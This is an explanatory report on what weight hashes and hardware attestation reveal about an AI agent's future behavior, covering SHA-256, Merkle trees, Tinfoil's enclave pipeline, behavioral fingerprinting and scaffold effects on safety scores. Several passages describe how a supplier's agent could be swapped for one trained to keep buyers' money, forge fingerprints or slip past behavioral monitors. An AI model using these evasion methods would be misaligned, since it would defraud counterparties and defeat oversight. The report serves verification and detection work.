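# What a hash of model weights tells a counterpart about the model's future behavior

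## Hashes, weights and attestation: what the counterpart receives

A model's weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and together with the network's layout they define it. A cryptographic hash of the weights is a short string of digits computed from the file that stores them. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives it, so the string identifies one exact set of weights. Some processors can also sign a statement about what software and data a machine has loaded, which is called attestation. With a hash and an attestation, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions) can show a stranger which network it runs on.

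The counterpart mostly wants to know what the agent is going to do. How much the hash helps predict this depends partly on cryptography and engineering, and partly on what anyone knows about the network it identifies.

Take a buyer whose purchasing agent has found a supplier. The supplier's agent offers a deal in which the buyer pays first, and it presents a hash of its weights along with the offer. If the supplier's agent honors the deal, the buyer gains 10. If it keeps the money and delivers nothing, the buyer loses 90. Walking away yields 0. Write *p* for the probability that the supplier's agent honors the deal; the buyer's expected gain from trading is then

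10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 90,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. At 95% the deal is worth 5 on average, and at 85% it costs 5. So the buyer can live with some doubt, though not much of it, and the practical question is whether a string of digits can carry the buyer's estimate across the 90% line.

### From weights to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "Can you deliver 400 units by Friday?" The program that runs the model splits this message into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. Layer after layer, the network multiplies those lists by its weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple fixed functions, until it arrives at a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

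*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the "temperature", which the operator sets. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, such as "Yes", appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. In an agent, some of the tokens spell out instructions to other software, such as an order to ship goods or move money, so a betrayal in the example is also a string of tokens.

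The weights stay the same throughout. A 300-token reply takes 300 passes through them, and the next customer's message is processed with the same weights. Outputs vary with the text so far, the operator's settings, random sampling and small rounding differences between machines. The network is a function *f*(*w*, *x*) that takes weights *w* and a text *x* and returns a probability for each possible next token. The hash identifies *w*, but *x* includes text the buyer has not yet written when the supplier computes the hash.

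### Hashing a file of hundreds of gigabytes

The usual hash function for this purpose is SHA-256, which turns an input of practically any length into 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. Two of its properties matter to the buyer, and *Hash Functions*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines both. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash as a given one. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find *any* two different inputs with the same hash.

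Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance stop different frauds. Second-preimage resistance stops a supplier from running its own model under the hash of somebody else's well-regarded model, because the supplier would have to match a value it did not choose. A supplier that builds both an honest model to show and a dishonest one to run has more freedom, because it can keep adjusting both files until their hashes agree. Only collision resistance prevents this, and it is the weaker guarantee. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits against collisions, meaning that an attack takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps. The rating against second preimages is 256 bits minus a correction for the length of the input. For a 60-gigabyte file, the correction is about 30 bits, which leaves roughly 226. Neither attack is feasible. The older SHA-1, which NIST deprecated in 2011, is rated below 80 bits against collisions,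 so a buyer should not accept it from a supplier that helped make the file.

If a model file is hashed in a single pass, checking any part of it against that hash means reading the whole file again. A tree of hashes, often called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes the version that Linux uses to check disks. The software cuts the data into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit into one new block. The software then hashes the new blocks, packs those hashes into blocks the same way, and repeats until a single block remains. The hash of that last block is the root hash.

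*Model weights*, a documentation page from Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models on secure hardware, includes a sample entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The entry contains a root hash beginning 0900ca6b and the size of the packed data, 62,578,683,904 bytes, roughly what 31 billion numbers take up at two bytes each. The data fills 15,277,999 blocks. Their hashes fill 119,360 blocks on the first level of the tree, 933 on the second, 8 on the third and 1 at the top. To check one block of weights, a machine computes five hashes, one for the block and one for each level above it, and compares the last with the root. The whole tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the data. A four-level tree can cover a little over a terabyte.

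The root's security depends on the hash function. Suppose two packages of the same size differed in some block but had the same root. On the path from that block to the root, the contents differ at the bottom and the hashes agree at the top, so at some level two different inputs must have produced the same hash, which is a collision.

A root hash depends on more than the weights. According to Tinfoil's page, two inputs determine it: the exact published revision of the model and a numbered specification of how the packing tool arranges the files. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the tool's documentation, adds that the tool mixes a value derived from the model's name and revision into the hashes. The same weights therefore get a different root hash if they are packed in another layout or published under another name. Anyone comparing root hashes has to know how they were computed, which is why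 Tinfoil publishes the method.

### How a machine proves what it has loaded

A hash alone proves nothing about a running machine, since anybody can copy 64 digits into a message. Attestation is meant to provide that proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the common vocabulary. An *attester* (here the supplier's machine) produces *evidence* about itself. A *verifier* compares the evidence with *reference values*, the measurements that a machine in the expected state would produce. A *relying party* then decides what to do with the result. In the example, the buyer's agent can be both verifier and relying party, checking the evidence with its own software and then deciding whether to trade.

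The processor measures a machine's contents at startup, but the machine reads the model weights from disk later, so that measurement does not cover them. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes Tinfoil's solution, Modelwrap, in which the processor measures the root hash of the expected weights and the code that rejects any data that does not match that hash.

Suppose the supplier runs its agent on a service of this kind. Going by Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the steps are then roughly these.

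1. Before anything runs, the supplier packs the weights and writes their root hash into a configuration file, which also fixes the other software on the machine. The file goes into a public repository. An automated build works out the measurements that a machine with this configuration ought to produce, and publishes them in a log to which entries can only be added.
2. The machine starts as an enclave, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator of the host computer can neither read it nor tamper with it. The processor hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the kernel's start-up command. That command contains the hash of the configuration file.
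3. The start-up code checks the configuration file on disk against the hash in the command, takes the root hash from the file and mounts the weights. From then on the kernel checks every block against the root as the machine reads it, and a block that does not match produces a read error.
4. The start-up code also confirms that each graphics processor, where the model's arithmetic will take place, is a genuine Nvidia device in its own protected mode. If the check fails, the enclave does not start.
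5. The processor signs a report of its measurements, together with a public encryption key that the enclave has just generated.
6. The buyer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with the published ones. It then confirms that its connection uses the key in the report.

The signature thus covers the weights indirectly, through a chain. The signed measurement fixes the start-up command, which fixes the configuration file, which fixes the root hash, which fixes every block of the weights. Changing one bit of the weights either creates a mismatch in this chain or changes the measurement that the buyer sees.

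The enforcing code matters as much as the hash. The Linux disk checker has an option that logs a bad block but still allows the read. A machine set up that way could hold the correct root hash and load different weights, so the buyer has to know that the measured software includes a checker that blocks such reads. The encryption key check in step 6 prevents a dishonest supplier from passing along a genuine report from somebody else's enclave while answering the buyer's messages from another machine.

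None of this costs much. Tinfoil measured model loading at about 80% slower when every block comes from disk, but this happens once, at start-up. After the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the disk checker has no further part in the work and the model runs at full speed. (It follows that the protection of the weights from then on rests entirely on the enclave.)

A match in step 6 is only as informative as the reference value. If the model's weights are public, the buyer can download the same revision, pack it and check whether the root matches. Tinfoil reports that packing Kimi K2, an open model of 554 gigabytes, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. If the weights are private, the buyer can't do this, but it can still confirm that today's root equals last month's, and therefore that the file hasn't changed, without knowing what the file contains.

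All of this depends on the hardware. Tinfoil's technical overview assumes that nobody can extract the chip's secret keys, and Birkholz and colleagues note that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in a number of ways. Researchers have broken such protections before. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions side-channel leaks, active attacks and tricks with memory addresses. From here on, this report assumes that the hardware and the signatures are sound: the chip measures correctly, the keys stay secret, the enclave keeps intruders out, and nobody forges a signature or finds a collision. This assumption is generous to the supplier, but it is worth making because the harder questions remain even if the buyer accepts all of it.

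### Two different claims

A buyer with a valid report can accept the identity claim, which is that these exact weights are the ones running on a particular machine. The buyer can settle this claim before the conversation begins.

Whether the buyer gains 10 or loses 90 depends on a behavioral claim, a claim about what the running system will do on inputs it has not yet received. In the example, the claim would be something like "with probability above 0.9, this agent will deliver after the buyer has paid". It covers every way the negotiation might go, including messages nobody has written yet.

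*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave technology, states that "The measurement is an identity, not a behavioural assertion." It adds that a valid report does not show that the measured code is correct or secure, or that a closed-source program does what its vendor advertises. Statements about a model's origin also identify the model rather than describe its behavior. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), in its guidance on signing models, separates integrity claims (this model has this digest) from provenance claims (this model came out of this process). A provenance claim may well bear on behavior, but only for someone who already knows how models from that process tend to behave.

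One remedy would be to attest to properties directly. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine that would attest to high-level properties of the code it runs, and Sadeghi and Stüble argued for the general principle because relying parties care about properties, not the particular binary. The same is true of the buyer. But some person or procedure must first establish that a program has the property. A machine can check a proof that an ordinary program is memory-safe. "Honors its deals" is a much vaguer property, and Schnabl and colleagues attest only to the score that a model with a given hash received on a given test.

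Suppose one supplier runs a model that honors every deal and another runs a model that keeps the money every time. Both can compute a root hash, publish a configuration and start an enclave, and both will pass all six steps, because no step tests how the model treats its customers. The buyer receives two valid reports with different hashes. If it knows nothing else about either model, it has no reason to prefer one supplier, and the reports don't change its estimate of *p*.

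## What a matching hash establishes

Suppose the buyer already has the root hash of a model it knows something about, and the supplier's report contains the same hash. The buyer wants to conclude that the supplier's agent runs on that model. Let *H* be the hash function, *w* the weights that produce the supplier's replies, and *w*₀ the weights of the model the buyer knows about. The conclusion needs three premises.

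1. The reference value is authentic: the value *r* on the buyer's list really is *H*(*w*₀).
2. The machine computes its replies with the file it measured: the value *h* in the report really is *H*(*w*).
3. The hash function is secure: nobody can produce two different files with the same hash.

The buyer compares the 64 digits of *h* with those of *r*. If they match, then *H*(*w*) = *h* = *r* = *H*(*w*₀), and since nobody has two different files with the same hash, *w* = *w*₀. The buyer checks only the match, so the rest of the argument depends on the premises, each of which can fail in a different way.

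The hash function must be collision resistant, as SHA-256 is. Otherwise, a supplier could show the buyer one file and run another with the same hash. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to give AI agents verifiable identities, includes collision resistance as a formal assumption of its scheme.

The link between the measured file and the replies is easier to break. In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) suggest that a model provider could send the hash of its weights with each execution of the model, and add that this works well when users trust the provider to report the hash faithfully. Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that with attestation, users trust the hardware manufacturer instead. But even on sound hardware, a machine could check every block of an approved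 file and then generate its replies from a second file. So the buyer has to know that the measured software includes the program that runs the model, and that this program loads its weights from the checked disk.

(There is also a route that needs no special hardware. With the zero-knowledge proofs that Jain and colleagues describe, a provider can prove that a particular network produced a particular output without revealing the weights. In 2023 these proofs were still slow for large models.)

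A false reference value deceives the buyer even when the machine and the hash function work perfectly. The supplier hashes a different model and tells the buyer that the result is the hash of Gemma 4 31B, so every later check matches. A buyer can avoid this by downloading Gemma and computing the hash itself. Any other buyer depends on whoever provided the value, and Cai and colleagues list a way to distribute or verify model hashes among the things attestation still requires. Ramil and colleagues find the same weakness in an earlier identity scheme by Huang and colleagues, where an outside issuer vouches for an agent's model. Someone who compromises the issuer can get it to vouch for a swapped model, and no runtime check will detect the swap.

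### What the buyer gains from it

If the premises hold, the supplier can't secretly run a different model. Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to substitute one. Cai and colleagues mention providers that swap in a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits and so needs less memory, and providers that reroute requests when the advertised model is busy.

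There is evidence that some resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known commercial models without documenting where the answers come from. The study found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used, and audited 24 model endpoints at three of them. Judging by their outputs, 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) did not match the model they were sold as. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score can have other causes, and that outputs matching another model are evidence of substitution but not proof.

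What is it worth to the buyer to exclude this? Suppose the buyer has good grounds to believe that the advertised model honors 96% of its deals, and that the cheap model a supplier might run instead honors 70%. (Both numbers are invented.) If *s* is the probability of a substitution, then

*p* = 0.96(1 − *s*) + 0.70*s* = 0.96 − 0.26*s*,

which stays above 0.9 only while *s* is below about 23%. If substitution were as common as failed endpoints were in the audit of resellers, *p* would be about 0.84 and the trade would lose the buyer 6 on average. A matching hash brings *s* down to zero, *p* rises to 0.96, and the same trade gains 6. Three resellers are a poor guide to suppliers in general, of course, but the buyer doesn't need to be sure of cheating for the check to pay. It only needs to put the risk above 23%.

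The check also detects changes much smaller than a change of model. Quantizing the weights or training them for one more step produces a file with a different hash. The check also rules out sending some requests, such as one in ten, to a cheaper model, as long as the buyer's encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine.

A match can also show that the weights weren't made for this particular buyer, if the hash was published before the buyer first made contact. Otherwise, a supplier could study the buyer's agent for a week, learn which phrases get it to pay early, and train a model to use them. If the hash in the supplier's report appeared in a public log in March and the buyer first made contact in May, the supplier can't have done this, because the weights existed by March and further training would have changed the hash. The log entry only needs to contain the hash, so the supplier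 can keep the weights secret.

The argument from dates still has gaps. The supplier may have trained its model in March to exploit purchasing agents in general, which could also work against this buyer if its agent is typical. Or the supplier may have logged a thousand hashes in March and picked, in May, the model that does best against this buyer. Choosing one model from a thousand allows far less tailoring than training does (about 10 bits), but a careful buyer would still want to know how many other hashes the supplier has logged. The date also applies only to the weights, so the supplier can write the model's instructions on the morning of the deal.

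### A hash as a pointer

The gain in the worked example depended on the 96%, which the buyer had to know from somewhere other than the hash.

In programming, a pointer is a value that shows where some data is stored and contains none of the data. A hash does the same job for a file of weights. Nobody can read a tendency to cheat, or even the number of layers, off the 64 digits. If *K* is everything the buyer knows or can find out about models, then

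P(honors the deal | the hash is *h*, *K*) = P(honors the deal | the weights are the file that *h* names, *K*).

If *K* includes facts about that file, the right-hand side can be far from the buyer's estimate for an unknown agent; otherwise the two are the same. How useful the hash is therefore depends on who has been able to examine the file.

With public weights, *K* can be large. Anyone can download Gemma 4 31B, put it through thousands of mock negotiations, study its internals and publish the results. If the hash matches, those results also apply to the supplier's weights. They may not cover the kind of deal the buyer is considering, but the buyer can run that test itself.

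Anyone can use public weights, which limits their value as a form of identity. Ramil and colleagues give the example of two agents from the same release, which have the same model hash. They class the hash as a "partial identifier", which picks out a group, and rely on cryptographic keys to tell the members apart. After a match to Gemma, the buyer still doesn't know who operates the agent or whom to sue.

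Sometimes a supplier keeps its weights secret but lets one auditor examine them. The buyer's *K* then consists of whatever the auditor chose to test and publish, and the buyer must allow for the chance that the auditor was careless or bribed. The hash connects the audit to the running machine if the auditor hashed the file it tested and packed it the same way the supplier did.

If nobody outside the company has seen the weights, a match shows only that the file hasn't changed, which is the use Jain and colleagues have in mind for proprietary models. A record of past deals can build up under one hash, but at a first meeting there is no record, and the buyer learns at most that the weights existed by a certain date.

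### Equal hashes and similar behavior

Hash functions are designed so that similar inputs don't produce similar hashes. The buyer therefore can't look up an unfamiliar model's hash, find the nearest familiar one, and expect roughly the same conduct. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by a single bit in the standard encoding of text, but the SHA-256 hash of "b" begins 3e23e816 and that of "c" begins 2e7d2c03. Only one of the first eight digits matches, about as many as in two random strings.

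Changing one bit in a model file gives it a hash unrelated to the original, however much or little the change affects the model. For example, if a weight of 0.5 is stored in bfloat16, a common two-byte format, flipping its lowest bit changes it to about 0.504. In a network of 31 billion weights, it would be hard to find any reply that changes as a result. Flipping the highest bit of the weight's exponent instead changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is likely to turn the model's output into garbage. A buyer who sees only the hashes can't tell which of the two altered models is broken.

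Two files can even have different hashes and compute exactly the same function. Consider a tiny network that takes a number *x*, feeds it to two hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output), and adds up the results:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x* + 4)

*y* = 3*h*₁ + 5*h*₂

For *x* = 2, the hidden units have values 3 and 2, and the output is 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 19. The file stores the parameters unit by unit, with the output weights at the end, as (2, −1, −1, 4, 3, 5).

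Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, changes the file to (−1, 4, 2, −1, 5, 3). For *x* = 2 the hidden units are now 2 and 3, and the output is still 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 19. The output is unchanged for every *x*, because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. But the file is a different string of numbers, so it has an unrelated hash.

A layer with *n* hidden units has *n*! orderings. That is 2 for this network and 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. For a layer of 4,096 units, a modest width in a language model, it is more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰. All of these files define the same function in exact arithmetic. (Real machines round their results, and with many terms the rounding can depend on the order of addition, so the last digits may differ.)

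Equal hashes mean the same weights and therefore the same function *f*(*w*, *x*), but different hashes leave open whether the models behave alike. A mismatch may mean that the supplier is committing fraud, that it is running the model the buyer wants with two units swapped, or that someone packaged the same weights under another name. An agent that cooperated only with holders of its own hash would therefore turn away some models that behave exactly as it does. A supplier with a bad reputation could also reorder a few units in minutes and offer the same model under a new hash that nobody has complained about.

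### Identifying a model by what it does

Since the buyer cares about the model's behavior, it might skip the hash and try to identify the model by that behavior. If the supplier offers no attestation, the buyer has to try this.

Small alterations are hard to detect from a model's output. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples per model version to distinguish the output of four models from that of their quantized copies. Accuracy was between 48% and 52% in every case, and guessing would give 50%. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy for the same kind of classifier on entirely different models. Providers can also evade such tests by recognizing well-known test questions and routing only those to the genuine model.

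An auditor who holds the claimed model's weights can do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that swap the model on some requests only. The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs each reply through its own copy of the claimed model, which assigns a probability *q* to each token. The surprisal of a token is −log *q*, so it is large for tokens the model would rarely write. Each reply then gets the score

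*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model itself would produce at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. Replies from the claimed model should score near zero. Honest providers choose different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first looks for the temperature at which the scores sum to roughly zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

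On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. In simulated audits where another model had answered one request in ten, it caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the worst setting, the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B, the substitute was its predecessor of the same size as served on the developer's own platform, and users sent ordinary requests. The test never caught a swap of one request in ten there, even with 400 prompts, and it caught a swap of one in four only 7% of the time. When another company served the same predecessor, the test caught a swap of one in ten 69% of the time. The test's ability to detect a substitute therefore depends on how the substitute is served, which doesn't affect a comparison of hashes.

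Agents leave more traces than text. A coding agent opens files, edits them, runs tests and reacts to errors, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, use these habits as a fingerprint. Their method, LIDAR, gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a function that mishandles blank text. In the second version, the instructions also require it to run the tests before it finishes.
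- The agent runs the tests, fixes a bug and runs them again. In the second version, the first run fails with a temporary error.
- The agent changes how a program cleans up usernames. In the second version, one of the supplied tests contradicts the instructions.

The six runs give one fingerprint of 272 numbers, which record, for example, whether the agent tests its work after the last edit and whether it looks for the cause of an error before retrying. LIDAR compares this fingerprint with 15 reference fingerprints for each known model. It needs separate references for each scaffold (the program that feeds a model its prompts and tools and acts on its outputs) because the same model works differently in different scaffolds.

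Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models from eight families in three scaffolds. It identified the right model 91.4%, 96.3% and 98.9% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. When the model could also be one that LIDAR had no references for, it correctly identified 71% to 76% of the known models and misidentified 12% to 15% of the unknown ones as a known model.

These are good results for a method that uses only an agent's actions, but they are a different kind of evidence from a hash. The paper describes its verdicts as behavioral evidence rather than attestation. In a trial with six models, hiding the model's name or rewording its final answers did little to weaken LIDAR. Nobody has tested it against a provider that trains one model to copy another's behavior. The paper cites one such attack, GhostPrint, in which a provider tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's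 fingerprint. A training run may therefore be enough to forge a fingerprint, whereas nobody can currently forge a SHA-256 hash.

One advantage of a fingerprint is that it describes the model's behavior. In one round of the blank-text task, DeepSeek V4-Pro replied straight after its edit, Kimi K2.7 reread the changed file first, and MiniMax M3 ran the unit tests. Someone hiring a coding agent learns something useful from this, even without knowing the model's name. The buyer in the running example learns less, because none of the tasks involves taking a customer's money.

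Ramil and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in their identity scheme. An agent registers its model hash on a blockchain, and other parties then monitor its behavior for signs that somebody has swapped the weights. To keep the scheme widely usable, they leave out trusted hardware. Since the weights also stay private, nobody can recompute the hash while the agent runs, so other parties can detect tampering only from the agent's behavior.

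The paper proves that if an adversary replaces the registered weights *w*₀ with *w*′, the monitor detects the swap whenever it is "behaviourally sensitive", meaning that at least one monitored quantity moves away from its usual value by more than a set tolerance *τ*. As a corollary, the adversary escapes detection exactly when every monitored quantity stays within its tolerance.

The paper reports no experiments, but it works through a hypothetical example using response time. An agent's slowest replies usually take about 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. One day the slowest replies take 280 milliseconds, and the owner gets an alert because the deviation of 80 exceeds the tolerance. A deviation of 30 would not have triggered an alert.

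The theorem is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its second supposition. Ramil and colleagues call this supposition empirical and say it is still unsettled which real attacks it covers. They recommend monitoring more quantities and setting the tolerances by statistical rules. The registered hash contributes little to the detection. In the proof, *w*′ has a different hash, but no one computes it, and the alarm would go off in the same way if the agent had never registered a hash. The alarm can also go off for innocent reasons, such as a slow network.

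The supposition is doubtful in the case that matters most to the buyer. A supplier could replace an honest model with one of the same size, trained to keep the buyer's money without delivering the goods. The new model would answer as fast as the old one and refuse as few requests. A monitor that tracked only speed and refusal rate would not detect the replacement, and the buyer would find out when the goods failed to arrive.

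## The same weights in different systems

A dishonest supplier can cheat a buyer without changing its model's weights. It can edit the instructions at the top of each conversation, so that "take the payment, then ship the goods" becomes "take the payment, then close the ticket". The buyer then loses 90 even though the hash still matches.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general point in a formula:

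*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

*B* is the behavior of the deployed system and *M* is the model's weights. *S* is the scaffold, which here includes the prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools. *C* is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what kind of task, and under whose oversight. This *f* stands for the whole system. The network function *f*(*w*, *x*) from earlier is one part of it, and an agent may run that function thousands of times in a single deal. A hash of the weights fixes *M* but not *S* or *C*.

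In their example, two systems that advise clinicians use the same model. Deployment A passes each question directly to the model and returns its first response. Deployment B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, A answers from the question alone, while B lists the missing patient information and makes no recommendation until someone supplies it.

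A and B use the same model, so any test of the model alone must give the same result for both. Since they behave differently, no such test can show which behavior a user will get. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data fit more than one value of it, and in this sense evidence about *M* alone can't identify *B*. It could if *S* and *C* were fixed or made no difference, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that neither is typically true of deployed systems.

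The argument is valid, but it doesn't make the weights irrelevant. If a model honored between 93% and 99% of its deals under every scaffold a supplier might use, the buyer could trade without knowing which scaffold was in place. How much behavior varies with *S* when *M* stays fixed is an empirical question.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test of this by giving three models four system prompts each. The first was a plain chatbot prompt. The second told the model to ask about missing details before answering, and the third told it to propose a plan and wait for the user to confirm. The fourth told it to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out something important. Two raters, who didn't know which prompt had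 produced which transcript, scored each one from 0 to 2 on three qualities, including how well the response helped the user verify it. The average scores on that quality for the 12 incomplete questions were as follows.

| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
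| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Claude got the top score on all 12 questions with the fourth prompt, which had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. Llama did best with the plain prompt, although the differences between its prompts fell just short of statistical significance. A prompt's effect therefore depends on the model and has to be measured separately for each one. Each average covers only 12 questions, so GPT-4o's similar scores across prompts are weak evidence that prompts never affect it. The scaffolds differed only in their system prompts, and none of the three scores measured honesty.

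### What can change under an unchanged hash

The network uses its weights only to turn a text into scores for the next token. A supplier can alter what happens before, during and after that step without changing the weight file.

- The system prompt is text that the operator puts before the conversation. The network computes its scores from the whole text so far, so an instruction at the top can shift the score of every later token.
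- The chat template is a pattern of markers that separates the operator's instructions from a customer's messages. The program uses it to join everything into one text. If the template puts the buyer's message in the operator's place, the model may treat the message as an order. Many templates are small programs, so a supplier could write one that slips in an extra instruction whenever a message mentions payment.
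- Sampling settings control how the program picks a token from the scores. Suppose a deal comes down to one token, with a score of 2 for "ship" and 0 for "keep". The agent ships with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. With a threshold of 0.9, the buyer should trade only at 0.5.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights in a separate file. Where the original layer computes *Wx*, the program computes *Wx* + *U*(*Vx*), with two thin matrices *U* and *V*. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and an adapter with an inner width of 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4%. That can be enough to train in new habits, and the file that holds *W* keeps its hash.
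- Tools turn tokens into actions. The model writes an instruction such as "ship order 1182", and the scaffold looks up the code for it. That code may contact a warehouse, or it may return the word "shipped" and do nothing.
- Memory and retrieval add text from elsewhere, such as notes from earlier conversations or pages from a database. This text reaches the network along with the buyer's message and affects the scores in the same way.
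- An output filter is a separate program that checks the reply before the buyer receives it. It can block the reply, replace it or send the request to another model.

### Six models in four configurations

Most suppliers aren't trying to cheat, so it matters how much an ordinary scaffold changes a model's behavior. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models in four configurations. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

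In the direct configuration, the model receives a question and answers it. In the ReAct configuration, it reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. The multi-agent configuration adds a critic, which is the same model with a different prompt. The critic checks the first answer for bias, flattery and factual errors, and the model may then revise it once. In the map-reduce configuration, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call (a "worker"), and combines the results in a final call.

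The questions came from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third, drawn from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with whatever opinion the user has just expressed. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analyzed 60,112. The discarded answers included 2,000 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced in place of Gemini 3 Pro, the kind of mix-up that a hash check would catch.

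Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe in the direct configuration, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic each lowered the safe share by about 0.8 points. Before collecting the data, Gringras had decided to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, and both scaffolds passed that test.

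These averages combine large movements in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, but the share of answers in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Both models had the same questions and scaffold. A prediction based on the average effect would have been off by more than 16 points for each model.

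The near-equivalence of the critic configuration is also partly an effect of averaging. With the critic, accuracy on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while scores on TruthfulQA rose by 4.1 points. (Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the test software, which Gringras discloses as a conflict. Without it, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points.)

Gringras built these scaffolds as reasonable defaults, not to make a model misbehave. But a supplier chooses its own scaffold, and a dishonest supplier would look for the prompt that does the most damage. A small average effect among well-meant designs therefore gives the buyer little assurance about a scaffold chosen to cause harm.

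### How the measurement contributes

Part of the map-reduce drop comes from the way the benchmarks measure safety. Three of the four use multiple-choice questions, and when the model splits such a question into parts, it usually leaves out the answer options. In the 150 map-reduce runs Gringras recorded, half of the original questions contained markers such as "(A)", but the first worker never received any, the second received them in 3 runs, and the third in 5. The workers therefore answered open questions, and the final call, which had the options again, had to turn their answers into a choice.

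The form of a question affects the score even without map-reduce. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open form, and the safe share on BBQ rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A simple program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these gaps reflect both the question's form and the scoring method.

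Gringras then restored the options to every worker's prompt on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers in the direct configuration and 157 with map-reduce, and it gave 186 with the options restored. DeepSeek gave 162, 101 and 141. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss and Mistral 63%, but Llama 4, which had lost 15 safe answers, recovered none. Missing options therefore seem to explain much of the drop for some models. The test can't establish the exact share, because the new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may have had its own effect.

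A company that runs these benchmarks through this map-reduce scaffold will still get the lower scores. But the 7.3-point difference doesn't measure how much worse a model would treat the company's customers under map-reduce. If a supplier's agent advertises a safety score, the buyer needs to know the scaffold and scoring method as well as the model's hash.

### One set of weights, two products

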